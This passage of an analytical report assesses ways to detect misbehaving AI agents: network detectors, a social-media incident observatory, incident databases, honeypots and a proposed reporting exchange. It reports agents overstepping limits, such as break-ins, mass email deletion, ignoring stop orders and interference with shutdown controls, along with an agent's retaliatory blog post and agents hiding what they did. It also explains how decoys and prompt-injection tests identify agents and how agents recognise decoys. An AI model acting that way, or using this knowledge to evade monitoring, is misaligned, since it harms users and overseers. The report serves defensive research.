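Both behaviour-only rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. This result supports the view of a software engineer who told Bollinger and colleagues that trying to distinguish agents from people by their technical traces would be "futile". Checking which service is at the other end of the connection avoids this problem, but only when the detector recognises the service.

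Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates how well the detector works. They had corrected it after earlier versions failed some of the same tests, and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent, when the evidence was freshest. Even so, it caught two of the agents in only three of five runs, and when they repeated the tests with administrator rights, it caught 11 of the 12. It raised no false alarms on nine harmless tasks, but nine are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one in three.

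In ordinary use, the detector scans once an hour and would miss much more. Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only from time to time, and found it 15 times. For many AI services, the detector can identify a connection only for the first one to five minutes after the computer looks up the service's address. It also misses agents that run inside a virtual machine or for only a few seconds between scans.

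A detection shows the employer that an agent exists, but not whether anyone permitted what the agent did. An approved agent that began emailing strangers would still appear on the approved list. The detector is more useful for building an inventory of agents, since a company cannot collect logs from agents it does not know it has.

### Privacy and trade secrets

All of these methods work better with more records, but most of the people and businesses in those records have done nothing wrong. Agent Detector never reads prompts or files, but it reports every hour which tools each user is running. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these reports add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for such monitoring and limits it to necessary data. French employers must tell staff beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also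 consult the works council.

Network monitoring can compromise users' privacy even when their traffic is encrypted. Canale and Soulis cite an experiment in which researchers inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's encrypted replies from traffic patterns. A monitor sensitive enough to recognise an agent may therefore also reveal what the agent's user is asking about.

Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names in cloud records with identifiers. This might protect an ordinary business, but it would do little for a frontier developer. They put the cost of a frontier training run at around $100 million, which only a handful of companies can afford, so the size and date of a job would often identify the customer. A rival could learn when to expect the next model. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing and also develop AI models, so if providers shared records directly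 with each other, some of the information would go to competitors. A regulator would be a safer recipient, although its database would be an attractive target for spies.

Better techniques could reduce the conflict, but in 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed classifying computing jobs without intruding on customers' privacy as an unsolved problem. In the meantime, providers seem unlikely to pool their data voluntarily. Bollinger and colleagues want an independent international monitor, but one of their interviewees called voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" and said that only regulation would get providers to share data.

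Training runs split across providers are hard to detect without a permanent pool of evidence, because no single provider has enough of it. Most of the incidents of 2026 required much less sharing. The owner of an affected website could send a cloud provider an internet address and a time, and the provider could warn the customer who was using that address without telling the owner who the customer was. Nearly all the edits to the German wiki came from Microsoft Azure addresses. If the moderator had sent Microsoft a few of these addresses on 2 June, and they belonged to OpenAI's account, OpenAI could have had a warning more than two weeks before its staff apparently visited the site. This would have exposed only one customer's activity. But the moderator took the posts for spam and had little reason to contact a cloud company.

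## The Loss of Control Observatory: finding incidents in public posts

Cloud and network records are mostly private, but users of AI tools often post screenshots when a tool does something they did not ask for. Arcadia's researchers rated this kind of evidence highly. The Loss of Control Observatory searches X (formerly Twitter) for such posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory, and AISI paid for its development.

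*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's method and first results. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that a system pursues something its overseers do not want while hiding something from them. The Observatory counts a broader set of "scheming-related" incidents, in which the system may be only misaligned or only covert, such as when an agent openly ignores an order to stop or lies about having saved a file.

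### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The first study covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers searched for posts that named an AI product or company, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and carried an image or a link to a shared chat. The word list includes "sabotage", "without permission" and "yikes". The search would miss posts that described an incident in text alone.

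A fast, cheap language model then discarded irrelevant posts. The researchers told it to keep any post of doubtful relevance, but it still removed 94.6% of the total. They sometimes call the remaining 183,420 posts "transcripts". That term overstates what the posts are, since fewer than 1 in 200 passed the next stage.

At that stage, Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, read each post and any text in its images, then scored the post from 0 to 9. Its instructions listed common causes of false alarms, including ordinary mistakes, refusals, complaints about political bias, and behaviour that users had provoked. When two scores were plausible, it had to choose the lower one.

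A post counts if it scores at least 5, which requires clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert. A scheming-related explanation must also be more plausible than an innocent one. The evidence can be partial and the behaviour minor. The researchers also leave out anything the model labels as an experiment. They would therefore exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face and those that filled the German wiki, because OpenAI was testing or training them. The Observatory mainly covers products that people use in daily life and work.

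One event can produce many posts, so the researchers grouped posts that described the same event. Software first grouped posts with similarly worded summaries, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that shared a product and a type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts were within 60 days of each other and their wording overlapped at least slightly. This left 690 groups. A final review of every group with three or more posts corrected some mistakes and raised the total to 698. The researchers call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as software used for it, so a model seems to have done at least part of the work.

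| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept by the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

One of the corrections looks wrong. The software had combined five posts about Replit, a coding tool, and the review split them into five incidents. The researchers' descriptions indicate that two posts report the same deleted database, two report the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of mistakes by several tools. The deleted database also appears to be the one Fortune covered in July 2025, three months before the study period. A few extra incidents hardly affect the total, but the Replit posts show that the Observatory dates an incident by when someone posts about it, which can be long after it happened.

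The score from 0 to 9 combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a well-documented minor incident can outscore a dramatic claim with little evidence. The model rates harm separately on a scale from none to catastrophic, but the form it fills in stops at "very high", so it cannot record catastrophic harm.

Nothing in the first study came close to one. Most of the harm was small or easy to reverse, though one coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of student work, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the agents behind the worst losses may have misunderstood their instructions rather than schemed.

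### An agent attacks a maintainer's reputation

The highest-scoring incident in the Observatory's database began in February 2026, when an agent running on OpenClaw, a free software framework for AI agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice".

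People posted about this on X between 12 and 15 February. "OpenClaw" is on the Observatory's list of product names, so a post with a screenshot needed only one word of alarm or accusation to match the search. The first model would keep such a post because it described an AI system acting against somebody's wishes. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the incident 8 out of 9, a score for behaviour that is severe, clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert. The agent had published the blog post publicly, so it was not covert.

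Six posts scored 5 or more. The software sorted them into two groups, one about the agent's second attempt under a different name and the other about the blog post. The final review treated both groups as one event within a three-day window and merged them into a single entry. In a more extreme case, one entry covered 112 posts about an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop.

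The matplotlib entry is unusually well documented. Shambaugh published his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which were not explicitly designed to produce such behaviour. Most other entries probably rest on a screenshot and the poster's description of what the agent was supposed to do. People can fake screenshots, and the main protection is the model's assessment of whether a post is plausible. Links to shared chats are more reliable because users cannot edit the conversation, but they do not cover agents that work outside a chat window.

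### How often the classifier is wrong

Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate or a detection rate. They tested the scoring on 52 posts, chosen to include both real examples and irrelevant material. Two experts scored each post, and the researchers measured agreement using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with the experts' consensus of the nine models tested, at 0.77.

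The model's apparent advantage over the experts comes partly from the method. A consensus evens out each expert's quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single expert. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also makes that model look slightly better than it would on new ones.

A more serious problem is that results on 52 selected posts are weak evidence of performance on 183,420 mostly irrelevant ones, where wrongly accepting 1 harmless post in 400 would produce half of the 895. The researchers could measure this error rate with fairly little work by having people read a random sample of accepted posts. A sample of rejected posts would show how many real cases the model missed. Other databases also need to test their automated classifiers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

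The total also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, 7 would have left 30, and 8 would have left only the matplotlib case.

Many real incidents never reach the model, because somebody first has to notice the behaviour, recognise that it is odd and post about it on X. Developers often cannot share their employers' material, and people who use AI in hospitals or schools are less likely to post there than programmers are. For these reasons, Shaffer Shane and colleagues believe that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count of 698. They are probably right, but some of those 698 could still be ordinary errors, even if thousands of real incidents went unreported.

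### The later counts

The most recent counts date from late August 2026, when the Observatory shared new figures with the Guardian. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a short online summary, puts the July figure at 306 and the increase at 93.67%, which implies 158 incidents in June. It also gives a total of 1,664 incidents by August, but no starting date for that count.

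That total probably counts incidents from January 2026 onward. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) says that the Observatory began monitoring in November 2025, but describes the 1,600-plus incidents as recorded in 2026. Subtracting the known counts from the total leaves roughly nine incidents a day from mid-March to the end of May if the total starts in January, or about seven if it starts in November. Both figures fall between the known daily rates before and after that period, which were ten and five, so either start date is plausible.

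July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day does not look like a record, because the researchers counted 319 incidents, or 10.0 a day, in the last 32 days of the first study. Unless the Observatory has changed its method or revised its earlier counts, July only returned to the level of February and March after a much quieter June.

### Does the rise show worse behaviour?

Incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days of the original study to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase that is far too large to be chance. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI, the study also counted posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI, which rose 1.3-fold. Incidents therefore grew from about 0.2% to 0.6% of the posts that passed this screening.

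They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Before accounting for the volume of posts, the counts grew by about 47% a month. After accounting for it, the coefficient they report implies growth of about 27% a month, so more discussion explains part of the rise but not all of it.

The remaining growth could come from more people using agents. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during the study period, and an agent with access to files can do things that a chatbot cannot. If people gave agents one million tasks in the first month and five million in the last, the 65 and 319 incidents would amount to 65 and 64 per million tasks, and the agents would be behaving no worse. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real number of tasks.

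Posting habits may have changed too. The matplotlib and email incidents both became widely known in the study's last month, and users who read about them might have recognised and posted similar incidents of their own. The Observatory removes repeated accounts of a famous incident, but it would count these new ones. Users may also have learned to attach screenshots to their complaints. Since the scoring depends on such evidence, a larger share of posts would then pass even if agents behaved as before.

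The summer figures make it harder to treat the counts as a measure of behaviour. If they were, AI systems would have misbehaved about half as often in June as in February and March, then twice as often in July as in June. Neither change seems likely. The Hugging Face intrusion became public on 16 July, so publicity might explain some of the July increase. Daily counts could test this, because a rise that began before 16 July would need a different cause.

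Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede most of these points. They write that the increase could reflect more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting or a greater tendency of models to misbehave. They cannot estimate that tendency without knowing the total number of interactions. They defend the method as a way to learn which behaviours occur in real use, where a model is not reacting to a test, and to notice sudden spikes that deserve investigation. They compare it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The regulator can learn from these reports even though it cannot verify every one.

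The comparison is fair if the aim is to discover new problems. In Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's story, Shaffer Shane says the evidence shows that such behaviour is already happening in the real world. A few well-documented cases are enough to support that claim. The Observatory would need usage figures from the developers to show that the behaviour is becoming more common per task.

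Eastern Eye also reports that a growing share of incidents fall into the more severe categories because they involve more deception or misalignment. This could be better evidence of worsening behaviour than the total number of incidents, since extra use alone would not change the mix of cases. But press accounts of the Observatory's August findings do not include percentages. The mix could also change because users are giving agents more access or posting only the most striking examples.

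### Other lists, other totals

Other public lists of AI incidents have totals ranging from 30 to almost 19,000, mainly because they count different things.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Two companies anonymously shared the remaining two. METR had found more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests but included only the most interesting. Anthropic may account for so many cases simply because it publishes more detail than other developers.

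METR grades how far each agent exceeded its limits and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both exceeded its limits and tried to hide it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

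The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its monitor from news articles and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. It interprets "incident" very broadly. One entry, *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), describes a successful emergency landing, included because the AI system prevented harm. Another covers roughly 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas.

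The OECD's monitor also has an entry for the news about the Observatory's July count, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. It therefore counts as one incident what the Observatory's database lists as more than 300. The entry's AI-generated explanation cites injury to people, although the Observatory says most of its cases caused no significant harm.

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is much narrower. ITWeb reports that it has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The article also mentions 53 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. If each of those cases had its own entry in the database, they would outnumber all the other entries.

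The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, also includes harm that people cause with AI. One entry concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory counted about three times as many in June and July alone, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the database contained only a small fraction of the cases in their first study.

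| List | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Incidents involving autonomous agents | 30 since 2022 |
| METR | Selected cases of agents acting clearly against users' intentions, including in tests | 44 |
| AI Incident Database | Harm linked to AI, including misuse by people | 148 added from May to July 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Misaligned or covert behaviour in real use, with evidence posted on X | More than 1,600, probably since January 2026 |
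| OECD | News events involving harm, possible harm and sometimes benefits from AI | About 18,700 |

Even lists of misbehaving agents can have little overlap. The matplotlib case, the Observatory's strongest, is not among METR's 44, because all of METR's public cases come from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI. Under METR's rule, tests count unless they are meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, but the Observatory would exclude it as an experiment.

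## Decoy systems that attract AI agents

The Loss of Control Observatory learns of an incident only if a user notices it and posts about it. A decoy system, or honeypot, is a computer or service set up only to attract and record intruders. It can catch an agent that nobody is watching. Some decoys imitate a whole server. Others are as small as a fake password in a file, and alert their owner when anyone tries the password.

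Security teams used decoys long before AI agents existed. In a May paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on detecting agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait at a Californian laboratory to track a West German hacker. A decoy has no legitimate users, so every visit deserves some suspicion.

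Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that decoys produce almost no false alarms. This is reasonable for a decoy inside a company's network, where staff have no reason to touch it and outsiders must break in to reach it. But on the open internet, scripts try to log in to every server they can find. These login attempts are real attacks, but hardly any seem to come from AI agents, so anyone looking for them still has to distinguish agents from scripts and people.

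### Palisade's decoy server

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, put a decoy for AI agents online in late 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the decoy, a fake server with a weak remote login. Palisade ran it at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave it web names that suggested sensitive government systems, and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

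The decoy used two tests to identify AI agents. The first was a prompt injection in its text, with an instruction to do something odd and unrelated to breaking in. Scripts cannot interpret such an instruction, and people have little reason to follow it, so any visitor that complied counted as a potential agent. The second test was how fast the visitor replied. In trials, the researchers' own agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. A visitor that complied and replied within 1.7 seconds counted as a confirmed agent. Speed alone could not identify agents, because most scripts also responded that quickly.

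The earliest results come from the paper and from *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by one of the researchers. Later results appear in the May paper and in a copy of the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*.

| Count | Attack attempts | Suspected agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's post, after three months | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| Paper, January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given |
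| Dashboard, December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| May paper, as of early 2026 | More than 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The latest figures amount to one confirmed agent in about seven million attempts. The 14 suspects may overstate the number of separate visitors. They came from seven internet addresses, according to the dashboard, and two nearly identical addresses account for six of the 14. Across about 21 million attempts, a test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would produce 21 false suspects.

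"Confirmed" means only that a visitor passed both tests. Nobody established which model it was or who had sent it. One early visitor obeyed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. A slow agent now seems just as plausible, since many newer models reason at length before each step.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues take the low numbers to suggest that autonomous hacking agents are not yet a significant force, but note that the decoy recorded only a narrow slice of attacks, mostly on low-value targets. The evidence is weaker still because the decoy would have counted an agent that ignored its injected instructions as a script. Between December 2025 and early 2026 it recorded more than four million further attempts and no new suspects. Agents may have been rare, or they may have stopped following injected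 instructions, which developers increasingly train models to resist.

### From spotting an agent to naming the model

One of Palisade's researchers has since helped design decoys that do not depend on tricking the agent. The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) require a visitor to supply something revealing before it gets what it wants. A decoy might offer access keys but release them only after the visitor writes a note explaining the change it plans to make. Models word and organise such notes differently, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. Some decoys also ask the visitor to name its model, as if this were a routine part of connecting.

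The researchers score each request by how much two models' answers to it differ on average. A request scores 0 if every model answers the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. Suppose one model opens its note with a verb 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. If that is the only difference, the request scores 0.7 for this pair. Someone who saw a single note, and thought the two models equally likely to have written it, could then name the right one 85% of the time. A simple page visit scores much lower because it gives the visitor few choices.

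In tests with 15 models, the decoys correctly identified the model about 90% of the time. In tests with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands), they correctly identified the harness in 92% of runs. The agents' writing helped to identify them even when they were told to give a false name.

These results come from agents that the researchers ran themselves. The text classifier always returns the closest match among known models, so it would mislabel a new one. The method also assumes that the visitor is an agent, which is what Palisade was trying to establish. It identifies the model but not its operator. A developer could use the result to search its own logs, but thousands of customers may be using the same model.

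### Bait for an agent with no operator

Palisade's server could attract any attacker. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, an undated online post from around the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, proposes bait chosen for an agent running without human control. Such an agent would need computing power, money and accounts, and could not easily pass an identity check. The post therefore suggests fake cloud services with few checks on customers, servers that look abandoned, and cryptocurrency services that do not verify their customers. Ideally, the bait would be of little use to anyone except such an agent.

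The post's author wants many decoys, ranging from obvious to well hidden, with their results combined on one public dashboard. Visits to only the obvious decoys would suggest that independent agents were still unsophisticated, while visits to the hidden ones would be a more serious warning. The author also wants to start early, to learn how many visits the decoys get before such agents are common. Mittelsteadt and colleagues similarly suggest placing decoys around clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, though they call the idea speculative.

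Decoys also attract criminals, who want the same things. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an agent that tried to use it as free computing power. The agent had instructions to find new targets, steal credentials and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. From outside, it would have looked much like the independent agent that the proposal is meant to catch. But Symantec had captured its full instructions, which showed that people had built it and set its goals.

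Symantec could read the agent's instructions because the agent sent them to the decoy, which was posing as the AI model that would choose its actions. A fake AI service may receive an agent's instructions as well as its commands, whereas a fake server receives only the commands, so a fake AI service is much better at showing whether somebody sent the agent. It is less good at showing what the agent would have done, because the decoy did not run any of the agent's tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes. Most of the at least 127,000 requests the decoy received were simpler probes. *Proof Over Prediction*, from another security vendor, Zenity, also reports people running attack agents on AI services they had hijacked.

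Some visitors to decoys are not attackers. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, published on 31 August, describes another fake AI service, which somebody had found and added to a network offering "free" models. An ordinary coding agent then sent it a working session, including file listings and the conversation history. The agent's user probably just wanted a free model and did not know where the requests were going.

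| Decoy | What a visit can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fake server on the internet | An attempted break-in, and perhaps that a language model was involved | Which model, who ran it and what they had ordered |
| Service that asks for written input | The likely model and harness | Who ran it and what they had ordered |
| Fake AI service | The agent's instructions | Who wrote them, and whether the user knew where they were going |
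| Fake credential inside a company | Use of a credential that no task required | Whether the agent had a fault, an outsider had hijacked it, or an employee had redirected it |

A visit to a decoy therefore cannot by itself prove that an agent is out of control. The Symantec agent's operators had told it not to wait for them, so an agent that never pauses may still be under someone's direction. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe distinguishing controlled agents from uncontrolled ones as an unsolved problem. An investigator would have to find the operator through payments, accounts or a developer's logs, and ask what the operator had permitted. If the operator had ordered the attack, as Symantec's evidence suggests, the attack would be a crime but not unauthorised AI activity.

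Decoy alerts are easier to interpret inside an organisation that runs its own agents, because it knows what each one is supposed to do. It can put a decoy where no agent's task should lead, and any agent that uses the decoy has probably exceeded its limits. An AI developer could plant files that look like a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and get an alert if an agent tried to copy them. Such alerts still need checking, since an agent told to search every folder might open a decoy file as part of its task. An attempt to log in with a fake password is stronger evidence that an agent has exceeded its limits.

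Decoys of this kind might have helped in July. If Hugging Face had planted a fake credential among the leaked ones that an OpenAI agent found on its site, it would have received an alert as soon as an agent tried the fake one, possibly before the break-in. The alert would not have shown that the visitor was an AI or that it belonged to OpenAI.

### What the May paper asks for

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose using decoys alongside other layers of detection, including digital identities for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, AI tools that sort security alerts, a standard format for warnings, and a body for sharing findings. The identities would make decoys more useful because an agent that strayed into a decoy by mistake could be carrying proof of who ran it, although one trying to hide would presumably carry none.

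For decoys themselves, the paper makes three requests:

- governments and philanthropists should pay for public research into which designs detect agents reliably
- organisations that already run decoys should start recording which visitors appear to be agents, even if the estimates are rough
- governments should encourage companies to develop products, for example by being early customers

The second request could produce results soonest. Amazon's MadPot network already has tens of thousands of decoy sensors, compared with ten addresses in Palisade's first deployment. New decoys can cost from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions.

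The third request responds to weak demand. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote that most potential customers did not see attacks by agents as a near-term threat, but that was two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Since then, SANS, a security training organisation, has summarised advice that treats decoys as a main defence. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser is less sure that companies will follow it. He has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys, and thinks companies may again put work that seems more urgent first.

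The decoy operator's security team would receive the findings first and could block the visitor. The findings would then go to the proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI developers, cloud providers and others would pool their signals. Combined data from many decoys could show the same agent attacking several organisations. But pooling also spreads mistakes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into research decoys, and other organisations then blocked those companies.

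Sharing information about decoys also conflicts with keeping them secret. Readers of the honeypot post objected that an agent might learn about decoys from public discussion, because developers train models on text from the web. The author replied that owners can publish the number of visits to a decoy without revealing its location, and that early agents would waste effort if they knew decoys existed. Both points seem right. An exchange could share a visitor's address and behaviour while keeping the decoy's location private.

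### Agents that recognise decoys or never visit them

AI models currently seem to fall for decoys more often than people do. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3, draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 professional testers. The models fell for the decoys 78.5% of the time and the testers 37%, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. If each decoy worked independently at those rates, three would catch 99% of AI attackers, but it would take ten to catch as many human attackers.

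Horizon3's chief executive says that models often suspect a decoy and open it anyway, Kantrowitz reports in *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*. He made the claim in a sponsored interview and has an interest in selling defences. There is little independent confirmation, but a test by another vendor, Tracebit, is consistent with his claim. Tracebit ran agents based on five leading models in an imitation company network, and its decoys raised an alert in every case, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Tracebit had not yet tested models stripped of their safety training, which attackers might prefer.

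This weakness may not last, because an operator can tell an agent what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified openly available decoys 19% of the time without special instructions and 97% of the time with a list of clues. If the agent avoided every decoy it recognised and had an independent 3% chance of missing each one, ten decoys would catch it only about one time in four. Custom-built decoys should do better because they lack the familiar signs. Fake credentials are even harder to recognise, because an agent can only test one by using it.

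The post on rogue agents concedes that a superintelligent AI would probably see through any decoy or not need what it offered. It defends decoys as a warning system for less capable agents that might appear first, a more modest and more convincing claim.

Decoys also miss every agent that has no reason to visit them. The agent on the Medicare portal was looking for health statistics, so a fake server with a weak login would not have attracted it. The agents on the German wiki were looking for somewhere to write. That wiki had been so quiet that it was almost an accidental decoy, and the sudden flood of edits was an obvious signal. A researcher could set up and monitor similar wikis, but they would also attract spam, which the researcher would have to distinguish from agents' posts.

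## The SAFE exchange: a proposal for sharing incident reports between organisations

Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), organisations would report incidents involving AI agents to a neutral body, which would analyse the reports and warn others. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that the chip company Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, published a draft of the proposal for comment on 4 August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft with other members of the alliance. Hugging Face had suffered the July break-in three weeks before the draft came out.

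SAFE still appears to be a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed the draft as a current request for comments. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the alliance that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December Nvidia released tools for testing AI models that it had built with alliance partners. But nobody seems to have announced that SAFE has started taking reports.

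### What members would have to do

SAFE is meant to include AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers".

Members would report any case where an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses, meaning unauthorised attempts that failed or caused no harm. Incidents would count regardless of motive, even if the agent believed its target was simulated, so Anthropic's three break-ins would be included.

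These rules suit break-ins better than other unauthorised activity. The German wiki let anyone edit its pages, so OpenAI's agents arguably needed no permission from the wiki to post there, even if OpenAI had told them not to post anywhere. An agent that emails a stranger without permission doesn't enter any system. Members could leave out such cases unless the near-miss rule covers them.

The deadlines in the table come from Axios and from the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, which adds the 72-hour limit.

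| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

The deadlines would be a significant change for an operator that has found a problem. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after finding it. The deadlines would do less for a target that already discloses quickly. Hugging Face published its disclosure a day before a report to SAFE would have been due, so the exchange would have helped only if the confidential report had included something the public one left out, such as the address of OpenAI's package server.

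SAFE's analysts would look for safeguards that keep failing in different organisations, and could publish tests, detection rules and sample configurations in response. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He also argues, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that the existing system for disclosing software flaws does not suit agents, because there may be no flaw to patch when a model uses access it should not have had. That is true of many incidents, but some also involve ordinary flaws. OpenAI reported one to the maker of its package server in July, and would still have needed to do so if SAFE had existed.

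The draft recommends independent governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. That independence will require more than a promise, because Nvidia started the alliance and is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so two of the five named drafters may soon be one company.

### From an unknown agent to a warning

Suppose a company that supplies hospital equipment belongs to SAFE. On Monday morning, its staff find that an unknown program used one of their service accounts over the weekend to open order files. The program also left a note in a shared folder describing its progress and suggesting what to try next. The staff suspect an AI agent, cancel the account's password and copy the logs to secure storage.

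The supplier cannot prove that an AI wrote the note. If SAFE accepted only confirmed cases, the supplier would have to keep investigating and might never file a report. Accepting suspicions would also bring in reports about ordinary criminals and faulty scripts, but it seems better for a first report, provided that the supplier explains why it suspects an agent. Analysts can compare several doubtful reports, but only if organisations send them.

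If the order files contained customers' data, the supplier would tell those customers by Thursday. It would send SAFE its first report by Friday, with the times of the activity, the internet address it came from, the account it used and the text of the note. If a university had reported activity from the same address two days earlier, SAFE's analysts would know that the supplier's case was not isolated, though they would still not know whose agent it was.

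Attribution could stall at the next step. The address belongs to a cloud provider, which may have promised to keep its customer's name confidential but could forward SAFE's message. The customer might be a testing firm running an agent for a developer, using a third company's model, and each of the three would have only some of the records. Or the customer might be another victim, like the Modal customer whose sandbox the July intruders used.

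The trail could also lead to an operator outside SAFE, which would have no duty to answer under the alliance's rules. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models account for most of the known incidents of 2026, had not joined by October.

SAFE could warn its members before the activity had been attributed, by sending them the address, the times and a few distinctive phrases from the note and asking them to search their logs. A member that found a match could cancel the affected password before the agent used it again. The address might be out of date within hours, but the phrases could stay useful longer, as they did for the volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents from the German wiki to other sites. A general warning that an AI agent was attacking hospital suppliers would give members much less to act on.

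The later deadlines fit the supplier poorly. After 30 days it could publish how the agent got in, but only the operator could explain why the agent was there. After 90 days it could report that it had strengthened its passwords, but the agent might still be targeting someone else.

### Records that explain the cause

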